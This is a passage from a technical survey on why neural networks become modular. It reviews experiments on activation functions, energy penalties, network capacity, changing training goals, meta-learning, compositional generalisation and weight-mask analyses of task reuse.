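This reuse let the 2019 networks follow some unfamiliar instructions. The experimenters switched on the input for "point away", added the input for "delayed pointing" and subtracted the one for "pointing". The networks then performed delayed pointing away. They had already practised that task under its own label, so only the combination of inputs was new. The same method failed for a family of tasks that involve judging whether two stimuli match.

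Learning many tasks together wasn't enough to produce clusters. The experimenters trained 256 networks with different activation functions, architectures, starting weights and L1 penalties. Of the networks that learned all the tasks, over 80% of those with softplus or ReLU had more than five clusters, while about 80% of those with tanh or a non-negative version of tanh had only two, the fewest the clustering method allowed. Starting weights and penalties mattered much less. The tasks were the same throughout, so conflict between them can't explain the difference by itself. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* also finds that the activation function influences which variables single neurons respond to.

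Liu and colleagues point out that functional clusters in these recurrent networks don't correspond to groups of strongly connected neurons, so a network can have functional modularity without much structural modularity.

Image networks can also split by task without being designed to. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Dobs and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects divided into two subnetworks, one for each task. Training on both tasks can therefore be enough to produce a split, but the result doesn't show that interference caused it. Telling faces apart may require different features from telling a chair from a dog, in which case separate subnetworks would form even if the gradients never conflicted.

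### Which values occur together

The training data can also determine whether separate neurons use less energy than shared ones. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with two constraints from biology: neurons can't have negative activity, and activity uses energy. In the basic model, the neurons encode several variables, and a linear map has to recover the variables exactly. The best network minimizes the sum of average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights.

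As with noisy ReLU networks, the result depends on the bias each neuron needs to keep its activity from going negative. Let s₁ and s₂ be uncorrelated variables with mean zero, each ranging from −1 to 1, and compare one neuron that carries s₁ + s₂ with two neurons that carry one variable each. The two arrangements differ in energy only through their squared biases. The separate neurons each need a bias of 1, which contributes a total of 2 to the energy. If both variables can be −1 at the same time, the mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, which contributes 4.

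If extreme values never coincide, so that |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 1, the sum can't fall below −1. The mixed neuron then needs a bias of only 1, and its penalty is half that of the separate pair. The two designs have equal penalties when the lowest value of the sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

Variables can be correlated and still end up in separate neurons, as long as all combinations of their extreme values occur. Dorrell and colleagues prove the exact condition for their linear model and show a dataset in which removing one data point turns the best network from modular to mixed. This sensitivity comes from requiring perfect recovery. When they allow small errors, very rare points no longer affect the network.

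They also tested nonlinear networks, one of which received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report, as numbers from 1 to 9, which region the pixel was in and where in that region it lay. With biological constraints (ReLU nodes and penalties on activity and weights), the hidden neurons separated the two variables when these varied independently. Removing the corner combinations from the data produced neurons that responded to both variables, but removing the diagonal combinations did not. Without the constraints, the network didn't separate the variables even when they were independent.

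A simulation of navigation produced a similar result. A recurrent network had to track an animal's position and displacement from a reward. When rewards were placed at random in some of the rooms, separate neurons encoded position and reward. When every room had its reward in one of two fixed places, neurons encoded a mixture of the two. Dorrell and colleagues use this to explain why two 2019 recordings from the same brain area gave conflicting evidence about whether rewards distort the neurons' code for position. *Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations Depends on Task Variable Range Independence* (2024), a workshop paper by the same group, applies the theory to working memory, where the brain only sometimes stores different memories in orthogonal subspaces.

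The modules in this theory come from the penalty on activity, not from interference, since every network in the basic comparison recovers the variables perfectly. The data determine whether this penalty favours separation. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* likewise concludes that specialisation can emerge only if the features of the environment are meaningfully separable.

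The linear model doesn't explain the clusters in the 20-task networks. If only one of two tasks runs at a time, their variables never reach extreme values together, so a shared neuron should use less energy than dedicated ones. But a nonlinear network can switch neurons off. In one of the 2019 networks, the input for one context task strongly inhibited the neurons that specialised in the other. A dedicated neuron then uses no energy while the other task runs, and in the example above, the shared and dedicated designs use the same amount of energy.

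### Limited capacity

Interference keeps impairing performance when a network is too small for its tasks. In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) trained networks with 16, 25, 32 or 64 recurrent units on different numbers of the 20 tasks. They measured structural modularity as Q, computed from the absolute values of the recurrent weights and averaged over five runs. In networks with 32 or 64 units, Q had no apparent relationship with the number of tasks. In networks with 16 or 25 units, which struggled to learn all their tasks, Q rose with the number of tasks.

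*Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture* reports that multitask training made recurrent networks more modular than single-task training did, especially when the tasks exceeded the network's capacity. Networks that received their tasks one after another became the most modular.

These results fit the idea that a conflict shapes the solution only if it remains in the loss. But sharing is also unavoidable with 16 units and 20 tasks, since there are too few units for each task to have its own. Wu and Gu suggest that modules let a small network reuse its circuits efficiently. They didn't test this by removing parts, and a higher Q doesn't show that the groups do different work.

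If overload produces modularity, a larger network trained on the same tasks should be under less pressure to become modular. The participant in the online discussion instead expected modularity to increase with size. Networks of 64 units are far too small to show which prediction is right.

The number of dimensions the network's activity occupies may matter more than the number of units. Two random directions in D dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√D, which is 0.71 for two dimensions and 0.1 for a hundred. Codes spread over many dimensions therefore tend to be nearly orthogonal and interfere little, by the formula for the last layer.

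Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?*, studied interference between tasks by training networks on task A, then task B, then A again. In each task, the network learned where six plants belonged on a dial in summer and in winter, with a fixed angle between the summer and winter positions. Task B used new plants and either the same angle, a slightly different one or a very different one. They compared a single recurrent network with one that had a separate module for each task. They also varied the dimensionality of the networks' activity by changing the size of the starting weights. Small weights led to fewer dimensions.

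The two designs performed about equally well when the activity had many dimensions, but when it had few, the modular network retained task A after learning task B, while the single network's performance on task A suffered more. The modular network also kept its codes aligned when the angles were the same and further apart when the angles differed greatly.

This is evidence about when separation helps. The experimenters built the modules and routed each task to its own, so training could not select between one module and two. Korte and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the starting weights also affects training in other ways. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) cites work by Johnston and Fusi, who found that explicit modules tend to emerge by themselves when inputs or hidden activity are effectively low-dimensional. With high-dimensional inputs,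 a simple readout can often solve even complex tasks without explicit modules.

### Separate neurons and separate subspaces

The contrast between softplus and tanh networks changes when one looks for modules among directions of activity instead of neurons. Saha and colleagues classed 74% of the neurons in their softplus networks as specialised for one of two unrelated tasks, but only 30% in their tanh networks. Removing neurons failed to separate the two tasks in the tanh networks, but rotating the activity partly separated them. Saha and colleagues calculated their double-dissociation score by taking the smaller of the two accuracy drops on the targeted tasks and subtracting the larger of the two drops on the untargeted tasks, with negative results set to zero.

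Whether the tasks look separate depends on whether we measure individual neurons or subspaces, for the same reason as in the retina network whose nodes carry a + b and a − b. Each neuron contains part of both tasks' codes, so removing it harms both tasks even when the codes lie in separate subspaces.

Interference does little to make training align these subspaces with single neurons. Rotating two activity patterns together leaves h_A · h_B unchanged, so they interfere just as much in the last layer. The next layer can also undo the rotation, so the codes interfere no more than before. The activation function and energy penalties on neurons that can't have negative activity do depend on the coordinates. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which may be why the choice of function matters so much when researchers look for clusters of neurons.

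Training on many tasks may still organise the directions. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* reports that such training reliably produces abstract representations, in which the code for one variable changes little when the others change. This happened even when only a fraction of the tasks were closely related to the underlying variables.

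Some codes can be separated only by a linear map that isn't a rotation. Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks to report either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a context signal. Removing neurons or rotated subspaces gave separation scores near zero. With a general linear map, removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion from 87% to 51% and left accuracy on colour at 84%. Removing the colour subspace had a similar effect with the tasks reversed.

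A linear map can separate two directions that aren't at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). But their dot product is 0.71, so updating the last layer for one would generally affect the other. Separability lets someone disable one ability and largely spare the other, but it doesn't guarantee that the two can be retrained without interference.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a flexible enough map could create modules that aren't there. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts as the learned maps scored 0.0009 on average, and maps trained on shuffled targets scored 0.010, compared with 0.26 for maps learned with the correct targets. The method failed on pairs of tasks with shared computations, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay. For those pairs, the best score across all settings of the linear map was 0.05 in softplus networks and close to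 zero in tanh networks.

A low double-dissociation score for related tasks doesn't rule out modules, however. Suppose a network has one module that compares stimuli and another that remembers them. Removing the comparison module impairs both the immediate and the delayed task, while removing the memory module impairs only the delayed one. Neither removal impairs the immediate task alone, so the score is zero even though the network has two cleanly separated modules. To find them, an experimenter would have to test comparison and memory separately instead of testing the two tasks.

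Leaving a variable out of the analysis can also make a modular network look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded only one object. When they analysed the network using only two of the objects, the neurons that encoded the third appeared to respond to a mixture of those two.

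## Training tasks that change, and models chosen by tests on new data

The argument that OOD benefits produce no gradient assumes that new situations arrive after training. If the training tasks change, a network encounters new tasks while its weights are still being updated, and how fast it adapts affects its later losses. People can also test several trained networks on new data and use the results to choose one. In both cases, an OOD benefit affects which network people end up with only through tasks or tests that have already taken place.

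### Modularly varying goals

In 2005 the biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that organisms are modular because their surroundings change in modular ways. Temperature and terrain, for instance, can vary independently, so an animal with separate systems for regulating heat and for moving can adjust one without changing the other. In the corresponding training regime, modularly varying goals (MVG), the task keeps switching, but every version uses the same subtasks.

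Kashtan and Alon tested the effect of changing tasks by using a genetic algorithm to evolve networks on the retina task. When the target was always "left AND right", the evolved networks were not modular. When the target switched between AND and OR every few cycles, they reported very modular networks, with one module for objects on the left, one for objects on the right and a small final part that combined the two answers. Only the final part had to change when the target switched.

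A genetic algorithm can reward adaptability when the task changes, because lineages that need few mutations to solve the new task spread after each switch. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, built a simplified model of this process that they could solve exactly. The model helps to explain why modular structure emerges quickly under changing goals, and suggests why evolution can be much faster under them than under a constant goal.

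In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team tried to replicate the retina result and failed. Their networks stayed non-modular under both fixed and switching targets, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of selecting parents. They used a simpler rule for choosing parents than the original experiment did, and they didn't attempt Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which evolved logic circuits. They argued that a general effect shouldn't depend on such details.

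Other simulations suggest that whether modularity evolves depends on the details of the setup. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that when mutations add random numbers to interaction strengths, a common choice, modularity evolves only in special situations. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that gene networks with alternating targets did not become more modular under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the target alternated. An earlier gene-network study found increased modularity, but it presented its two partly overlapping targets at the same time instead of in turn, and differed in several other ways.

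### Networks tuned to one switch

The team's own explanation was that repeating a single switch may reward networks tuned to that switch, and such networks needn't be modular. For example, suppose a retina network has a node p that is +1 if both halves contain an object and −1 otherwise, and a node q that is +1 if at least one half does and −1 otherwise. The sum p + q is 2 with two objects, 0 with one and −2 with none. If the final node computes p + q − 1, the network solves AND, and changing the bias from −1 to +1 makes it solve OR. The modular network needs the same change, but this network isn't modular, because p and q each depend on all eight pixels.

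The modular network can solve a new target such as "left but not right" by changing one weight, so that the final node computes a − b − 1. In the other network, p and q have the same values whether a lone object is on the left or the right, so no change to the final node can solve this target.

Gradient descent can also end up tuned to a repeated switch, without any competing lineages. Take three weights and two tasks with the losses

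L_A = w₂² + w₃²

L_B = w₁² + (w₃ − 1)²

The weights (5, 0, 0) solve task A, and training on A alone would leave them there. Training on B moves them to (0, 0, 1), and returning to A moves them to (0, 0, 0). The first switch changes w₁ by 5 and w₃ by 1, but every later switch changes only w₃ because w₁ stays at the value it reached during task B. Later switches therefore require a smaller change, even though no gradient step takes the next task into account.

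If a model's output is linear in its weights and each task has solutions with zero squared error, alternating between two tasks, and training to convergence each time, moves the weights towards the two solutions, one for each task, that are closest together. This minimises the change in weights needed to switch between those two tasks, but switching to a third may still require large changes.

The team had expected modular networks to do better because there are fewer weights to search when a switch affects only one module. But the network with p and q, which isn't modular, needs just as few changes when the task switches between AND and OR.

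They called a change from one loss to another modular if there are two networks, one good at each loss, that differ only in the weights of a single submodule. A commenter pointed out that if a task needs only 10% of a network's weights, nearly any change fits this definition, because that 10% can count as the submodule and hold a complete solution to either task.

The failed replication doesn't establish that tuning was the cause. The team acknowledged that their algorithm might have been unable to find modular solutions under these conditions. On the same retina task, Clune and colleagues obtained modular networks from a wiring cost alone.

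### Tasks that never repeat

To prevent tuning, the team proposed drawing tasks at random from a large set with the same subtasks, and rarely or never showing a network the same task twice. They thought this might either leave modular networks as the only good solutions or prevent training from converging.

A commenter tried a small version with gradient training. Each image showed two handwritten digits, x and y, side by side. For some networks, the target was x + y for all 100 passes through the data. For the others, it was ax + by, where a and b were random non-zero integers from −8 to 8 that changed every ten passes. In the last ten passes, a and b were both 1, so all the networks finished on the same task.

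To measure modularity, the experimenter kept one digit fixed, replaced the other, and compared the network's activations before and after, v and w, using the score

|v − w| / √(|v||w|)

In a modular network, the activity that belongs to the fixed digit shouldn't change, so a lower score suggests more modularity. The score averaged 0.68 with the fixed target and 0.55 with changing targets, with spreads of about 0.02 and 0.05, respectively, over roughly four runs each. One or two further runs with changing targets failed to learn anything useful.

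The experimenter was not satisfied with this score, which has serious weaknesses. Rotating the activity doesn't change any distances, so a layer whose nodes carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 gets the same score as one whose nodes carry x and y. Adding the same positive constant to activations that are all positive also lowers the score, because v and w become longer while their difference stays the same.

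On the other hand, a drop of about 20% is larger than it looks. Suppose that replacing a digit turns the affected activity into a perpendicular pattern of the same length. A network in which all the activity changes then scores 1.41, and one in which half of it (by squared length) stays fixed scores 1, which is only 29% lower. The result justifies running a better experiment, but it is weak evidence that training on changing tasks produces modules.

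Even an ideal version of this experiment might not produce separate neurons. The networks had two nodes in their second-to-last layer. For x + y alone, one node that carries the sum is enough. To handle every ax + by by changing only the final weights, the two nodes have to carry x and y in a recoverable form, but a mixture will do:

ax + by = ((a + b)/2)(x + y) + ((a − b)/2)(x − y)

So training on tasks that never repeat can reward a network for keeping both digits available in separate directions of activity, without further rewarding it for giving each digit its own neuron.

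### Loss after an adaptation step

When tasks change during ordinary training, each gradient step still follows the slope of the current loss. Meta-learning puts adaptability into the loss itself. In one widely used method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), the designer draws tasks T from a distribution and minimises

J(θ) = E_T [ L_T(θ′) ], with θ′ = θ − α∇L_T(θ)

where E_T is the average over tasks and α is the size of the adaptation step. The network's loss on a task counts only after it has taken a gradient step on that task. By the chain rule, the gradient for one task is

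(I − α∇²L_T(θ)) ∇L_T(θ′)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²L_T(θ) is the matrix of second derivatives. This matrix captures how a change in the starting weights would alter the adaptation step. For small α, the loss after adaptation is approximately L_T(θ) − α|∇L_T(θ)|², so among weights with the same initial loss, training favours those from which one step brings a larger improvement.

A chain of two weights shows the difference from ordinary training. Let the output be uvx and the correct answer cx, where c is 1 in one task and −1 in the other. If x² averages 1, the loss on a task is (uv − c)², and its average over the two tasks is (uv)² + 1. Every setting with v = 0 minimises that average, so ordinary joint training has no preference between u = 1 and u = 2. But an adaptation step from v = 0 changes v to 2αuc, and the loss becomes

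(1 − 2αu²)²

With α = 0.1, this is 0.64 for u = 1 and 0.04 for u = 2. The meta-learning gradient therefore raises u until u² = 5, at which point one step solves either task exactly.

From there, one step also solves the task with c = 3, which never occurred in training. That later benefit did not influence the weights. Training selected for fast adaptation to c = 1 and c = −1, and the ability to adapt to c = 3 was a side effect. This required no modules, since one larger weight was enough.

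*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) analyses methods that save computation by avoiding second derivatives. One part of their updates reduces the expected loss. Another raises the dot product between gradients from different batches of the same task, so that a step on one batch improves performance on the other. If the batches used modules with no weights in common, this dot product would be zero. The second part therefore favours weights that help on both batches, and does not favour dividing a task among separate modules.

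### Conditions for recovering the modules behind a set of tasks

Meta-learning can recover the parts underlying a set of tasks if the tasks and the architecture are suitable. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) generated tasks with a teacher network that had M modules, each a set of weights. Each task adds together up to K modules in some proportion, and the resulting weights determine the correct answers. The student is also a hypernetwork, a network that generates the weights of another network. It is given examples from each task but not the teacher's mixture, so it has to infer a mixture of its own modules.

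Schug and colleagues proved that a student with zero training loss can solve every combination of modules, including new ones, under three main conditions:

- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The tasks are connected, meaning that no group of modules appears only in isolation from the rest.
- The student has the same number of modules and hidden nodes as the teacher.

The theorem also assumes unlimited examples for each task and some technical conditions. The number of training tasks it requires grows linearly with the number of modules, while the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

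The training pairs must connect all the modules. With six modules, for example, training on the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 and 5–6 covers every module, but the student may still fail on the pair 1–6. Hidden nodes have no natural order, so the student can arrange the nodes of modules 1 to 3 in one order and those of modules 4 to 6 in another. Adding module 1 to module 6 then combines weights that belong to different nodes. Adding the pair 3–4 to training forces the two orders to agree.

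Too much capacity causes a different failure. A student with at least as many modules as there are training tasks can fit each task with its own module, without finding the parts the tasks share. In the experiments, a little extra capacity helped training succeed. But when the tasks were discrete combinations, recovery got noticeably worse once the student had more than about eight times the teacher's hidden nodes or twice its modules. Extra capacity did not cause this decline when the proportions varied continuously.

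Hypernetworks performed well on new combinations of modules when the training tasks included every module. MAML on an ordinary network and ANIL, which adapts only the last layer, both failed. When a module was missing from training, the hypernetworks did worse than either method, which suggests that the hypernetworks' earlier success depended on the modules. Hypernetworks also did better in two simulated grid worlds, where the experimenters combined an agent's preferences or goals in new ways. But accuracy fell when a new task combined more modules than any training task had.

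These results are for architectures that people had already designed to combine modules. The theorem also identifies the teacher's modules only up to a linear transformation, so each of the student's modules may mix several of the teacher's. It applies to networks that have reached zero loss, and Schug and colleagues can't guarantee that gradient training will reach it. They note that even modular architectures often collapse into solutions that treat each combination as a separate whole.

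A more recent failure fits the condition on connected tasks. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) meta-trained a hypernetwork on one-dimensional versions of the ARC puzzles, a set of abstract reasoning problems. The network had learned the transformations separately, and it exactly solved almost none of the new puzzles that combined them. In experiments by Schug and colleagues, hypernetworks also did poorly on combinations of modules when each training task had used only one module. The comparison is loose, because combining transformations of a puzzle differs from adding weights.

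### Broad task coverage in ordinary networks

Networks without built-in modules can also learn to handle new combinations if training covers enough tasks. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used the same kind of teacher but gave the student, a plain fully connected ReLU network, a description of each task. The student's performance on unseen combinations improved as the number of training tasks grew and, given enough data, as the network got larger.

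The networks' scores are R², the share of the variation in the correct answers that a network accounts for. The number of training tasks needed to score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules and up to three per task, large enough networks scored from 0.95 to 1.00 on unseen combinations of modules. This held whether the task description was a list of modules, a sentence, a scrambled code or a few worked examples.

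A larger network also has more room to memorise, so the improvement with size needs an explanation. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a plain network can approximate the whole family of tasks using a number of neurons that grows linearly with the number of modules. The number needed to memorise every task would grow exponentially. A bias towards simple functions could therefore favour the general solution, but it is still unknown under what conditions SGD is guaranteed to find it.

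Their result seems to conflict with the earlier teacher-student experiments, in which excess capacity was harmful. This may be because the earlier students had to infer a mixture for each task without a description, and spare modules let them form a private mixture instead.

The choice of training tasks mattered here too. Networks did badly if a module never appeared or if groups of modules never met. A few very common modules did no harm, whereas a few very rare ones clearly did. Other studies agree that variety matters more than volume:

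- In vision models, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found that success on new combinations depended on the diversity of the training data, not merely on its amount. Wider coverage led to representations in which each concept adds its own component. Two pretrained models, DINO and CLIP, seemed to have this structure only in part.
- *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports that training on 16 of 64 robot tasks, chosen to preserve the relevant pairings of instruction elements, gave a success rate of 78.2% on unseen tasks. Training on all 64 gave 78.6% overall.
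- For reasoning in language models, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) derives conditions under which the training text determines the underlying skills and their connections.

In all these cases, training can improve performance on combinations it never includes. This is consistent with the argument about gradients, since the missing combinations still don't influence the weights. Broad coverage works because it makes solutions that fail on the missing combinations harder to reconcile with the training data, or more complicated than the general solution.

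It is less clear whether the successful networks are modular. Redhardt and colleagues found that a linear readout of hidden activity could identify the modules in a task, but less accurately in networks that generalised poorly. In four image generators, readout accuracy also correlated with success on prompts like a panda with melon as eyes, with R² between 0.49 and 0.76.

A readout that identifies the parts of a task doesn't show that separate parts of the network carry them out. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network that is right on nearly all tasks must distinguish the parts of those tasks in some recoverable way. They did not remove parts of the networks to test for functional modularity.

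### Minibatches as small changes of task

Under SGD, the loss function changes slightly at every step even when the task is fixed, because each minibatch contains different examples. The AI Safety Camp team wondered whether this might act like varying goals and explain some of the modularity in modern networks. This variation is very mild, since the correct answer for a given input never changes.

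Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the effect for small learning rates. If training goes through m batches in random order, the weights on average follow the path of steepest descent on a modified loss,

L(θ) + (η/4m) Σₖ |∇Lₖ(θ)|²

where Lₖ is the loss on batch k. The extra term equals a penalty on the length of the full gradient plus a penalty on how much the batch gradients differ from it. Adding this term explicitly improved held-out accuracy when the learning rate was small. The derivation requires the learning rate times the number of batches to be small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation.

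This penalty gives little direct support to modularity. Suppose there are two batches, one with examples of task A and the other with examples of task B. The penalty is then

(η/8)(|∇L_A|² + |∇L_B|²)

The penalty doesn't contain the dot product of the two gradients, so for gradients of given lengths it is the same whether the tasks help or harm each other. The shared weight from the section on interference, stuck at 1.25 between targets of 1 and 1.5, has two gradients of length 0.5. With η = 0.1, the penalty is 0.00625, a tenth of the average loss of 0.0625. A separate weight for each task would remove the penalty, but it would also remove the much larger loss, so training already favored separate weights without the penalty.

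The penalty is zero for any network that fits every training example exactly, so if a modular network and a mixed one both do, they have the same modified loss.

The penalty could still influence which minima training moves towards, because gradients are larger around sharp minima. The AI Safety Camp team reported that modular solutions seemed to have broader minima in early experiments on the retina task, but gave no figures. If that also holds in large networks, minibatch training would have a slight bias towards modularity. This bias would come from the shape of the training loss, not from practice at adapting to new tasks.

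### Choosing among finished models

Developers can choose between trained models by testing them on new data, even when the gradient doesn't reflect performance on that data. In underspecified problems like those D'Amour and colleagues describe, such a test can distinguish runs that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, even if the runs differ only in their random seed.

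*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling new distributions is incomplete unless it includes a rule for choosing among the models it produces. Earlier studies had differed so much in their data, architectures and selection rules that their methods were hard to compare fairly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared nine methods on seven datasets, using three selection rules. When carefully implemented, ordinary training to minimize average error matched the state of the art across all the datasets.

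Such a choice can change the result only so much, because picking one of N runs supplies at most log₂ N bits of information, which is 3 bits for eight runs and about 10 bits for a thousand. If a single run has some property with probability p, the chosen run has it with probability at most Np, since at least one of the N runs must have the property. A structure that training produces once in a million runs has at most a one in a thousand chance of appearing in the best of a thousand.

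Choosing among runs has more effect when modular networks are fairly common. Suppose 10% of runs produce a modular network and a developer keeps the best of ten. If every modular network beats every mixed one on the developer's test, the chosen network is modular with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If modularity is unrelated to the score, the probability stays at 10%.

So selection by developers favours modularity only as far as modularity improves the test score. Tests of outputs measure behaviour, and the two skull networks show that very different internal structures can produce the same behaviour. A developer could instead retrain each candidate briefly on a new task and keep the one that learns fastest. That would select for adaptability, though the network with p and q would pass such a test if the task changed from AND to OR.

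Twenty rounds of selection, each keeping the best of eight variants of the previous winner, together supply up to 60 bits of information. Developers make similar repeated choices when they refine architectures and training recipes over many generations of models, and this process resembles competition between lineages more than a single gradient run does. A choice that carries little information can also have a large effect. For example, deciding whether to add a wiring penalty takes one bit, but the penalty then acts on every weight at every training step.

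Comparisons of academic methods can't show how AI companies choose among their own candidates. Fully training a very large model is expensive, so companies presumably have few finished runs to choose from. They have more choice among small trial runs, mixtures of training data, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during a run). Even with few candidates, a test used to choose a model no longer gives an unbiased estimate of its performance on new data. The winner of a large comparison scores well partly by luck, so it will tend to do somewhat worse on a fresh test.

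## Whether the modules that training favours are the ones that would generalise

A wiring penalty, noise that grows with activity or a varied set of tasks can each cause training to produce a modular network. None of them guarantees useful boundaries between the modules, because the boundaries depend on the training data, the loss and the architecture. A modular network handles a new situation better only if its modules match the things that vary separately in that situation.

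### A module for two features that always occur together

Suppose a network receives three facts about a photograph, each as +1 for yes or −1 for no: whether it shows a cow, whether the ground is grass rather than sand, and whether it is daytime. The network has to report whether there is a cow and whether it is daytime. In the training photographs, every cow stands on grass and every photograph of grass shows a cow, so the first two inputs are always equal. One solution with zero training loss has two modules, one that computes (cow + grass)/2 and one that copies the daylight input. This network is modular in structure, because the modules have no connections between them, and in function, because removing the cow module destroys the report on cows and leaves the report on daylight intact.

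If the training set contained no cows at night, this network would still recognise a cow at night, provided it stood on grass, because the cow module was trained on cows on grass and the daylight module was trained on dark scenes. For a cow on sand, however, the cow module outputs (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which is halfway between "cow" and "no cow".

The matching condition is that every module receives a combination of values it also received in training, even if the other modules were then receiving something else. The part that combines the modules' outputs has to meet the same condition. In the retina task, the modular network meets it for the missing pair, L2 with R2, because only the pairing is new. Matching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but without it some part of the network has to process a combination of values it never received in training.

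A module that read only the cow input would still work when the cow is on sand. But it has the same training loss as the mixed module, and the usual penalties don't reliably favour it. Weight decay favours the mixed module, because the squares of its two weights of ½ add up to 0.5, while a single weight of 1 has a square of 1. The L1 penalty is the same for both. A penalty on the number of connections favours reading one input, but it doesn't favour the cow input over the grass input.

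### The same operation learned twice

A network can also fail to match a task by learning one operation twice. Suppose it has to compute a + b and c + d, and c and d are always below 50 in training. A network that uses one adder for both sums could handle larger values of c and d, because the adder was trained on such values for a and b. A separate adder for c + d would have been trained only on values below 50.

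Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested whether networks reuse operations in this way. They trained a network, froze its weights and trained a mask that kept or removed each weight. The mask's loss combined the error on one subtask with a penalty for each weight kept, so the mask kept roughly the weights that the subtask needed.

One task was to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations shared the same inputs and outputs, and an extra input indicated which one to perform. The weights used for addition and those used for multiplication overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in between. In an ordinary feed-forward network, the addition weights alone gave 100% accuracy on addition and 0% on multiplication. But the separation was incomplete, since removing the addition weights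 cut accuracy to 69% on multiplication as well as to 13% on addition. Removing the multiplication weights, which were 3.8 times as numerous, cut accuracy to 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, removing either set left accuracy at 6% or less on both operations.

Another task was double addition, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The table shows the accuracy on each sum after the experimenters removed the weights needed for one of the sums.

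| Weights removed | Feed-forward: a + b | Feed-forward: c + d | LSTM: a + b | LSTM: c + d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

So the networks had learned addition twice. To check that the masks could detect a shared adder, Csordás and colleagues copied one pair's input and output weights to the other pair, which made the two pairs indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. There may have been more than two adders, because when the researchers removed one sum's hidden weights but left the input and output layers intact, accuracy stayed at around 90% on both sums.

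They found little reuse in other tasks too. One network learned to classify handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently in each task. A new first layer can undo each scrambling, so the later layers could have stayed the same. Yet as long as the network had enough free weights, each new task shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones. In a language task called SCAN, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into moves. After training a network on every kind of command, the experimenters trained a mask on examples that included "jump" alone but never in combination with other words. Other verbs appeared in combinations, so these examples still illustrated every rule. The weights that the mask kept still did poorly on combinations with "jump", which suggests that the network had used some weights only for particular combinations.

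Csordás and colleagues suggest that the obstacle is routing. To share an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same neurons in the same format, then send the answers to different outputs. The same weights also have to transform the data. In these experiments, sharing depended more on whether two tasks had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation. This may be why the bias towards shared pathways in gated linear networks doesn't help here, since the two sums start with no inputs or outputs in common.

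The image classifiers may have had the cow-and-grass problem. Removing the weights that only one class needed cut accuracy on that class by 40 to 60% and had little effect on the others. Without the airplane weights, the classifiers often labelled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

These networks are small and several years old, and some later results differ. Redhardt and colleagues cite 2023 work by Lepori, Serre and Pavlick in which networks without built-in modules developed modular subnetworks.

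### Separate groups that don't divide the work

Wiring a network into separate groups doesn't ensure that each group specialises in one part of the task. In the two-digit experiment by Béna and Goodman, two of the three measures showed specialisation only when the sub-networks had very few connections between them. The third used masks, like those of Csordás and colleagues. For each digit, a mask kept the 5% of weights most useful for recognising it, and the measure compared how many of these lay in each sub-network. This measure began to rise at lower Q than the other two, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4, where 11% of the cross-connections were present.

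Their later paper, *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tests the role of the training data more directly by varying how often the two digits are the same. When the digits were highly correlated, the sub-networks didn't specialise, because recognising one digit already revealed a lot about the other. Specialisation was stronger when the two sub-networks received letters from different parts of the alphabet. So even with fixed wiring, specialisation depended on which things varied separately in training. The experiments didn't measure accuracy after the correlation had changed, so they don't show how much a lack of specialisation would reduce it.

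When both sub-networks received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise two digits by itself. If larger networks behave the same way, spare capacity would weaken the pressure to specialise.

### Networks that start out modular

Qian and colleagues tested what happens when the modules do match the task. Their target functions had the form

f(x₁, x₂) = χ[ψ₁(x₁) + ψ₂(x₂)]

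Each input passes through its own function, ψ₁ or ψ₂, and χ acts on the sum. In the modular network, each input fed a separate block of neurons, and later layers combined the blocks' outputs. A "bottleneck" network had the same shape, except that both inputs fed the whole first layer. A third network was fully connected throughout.

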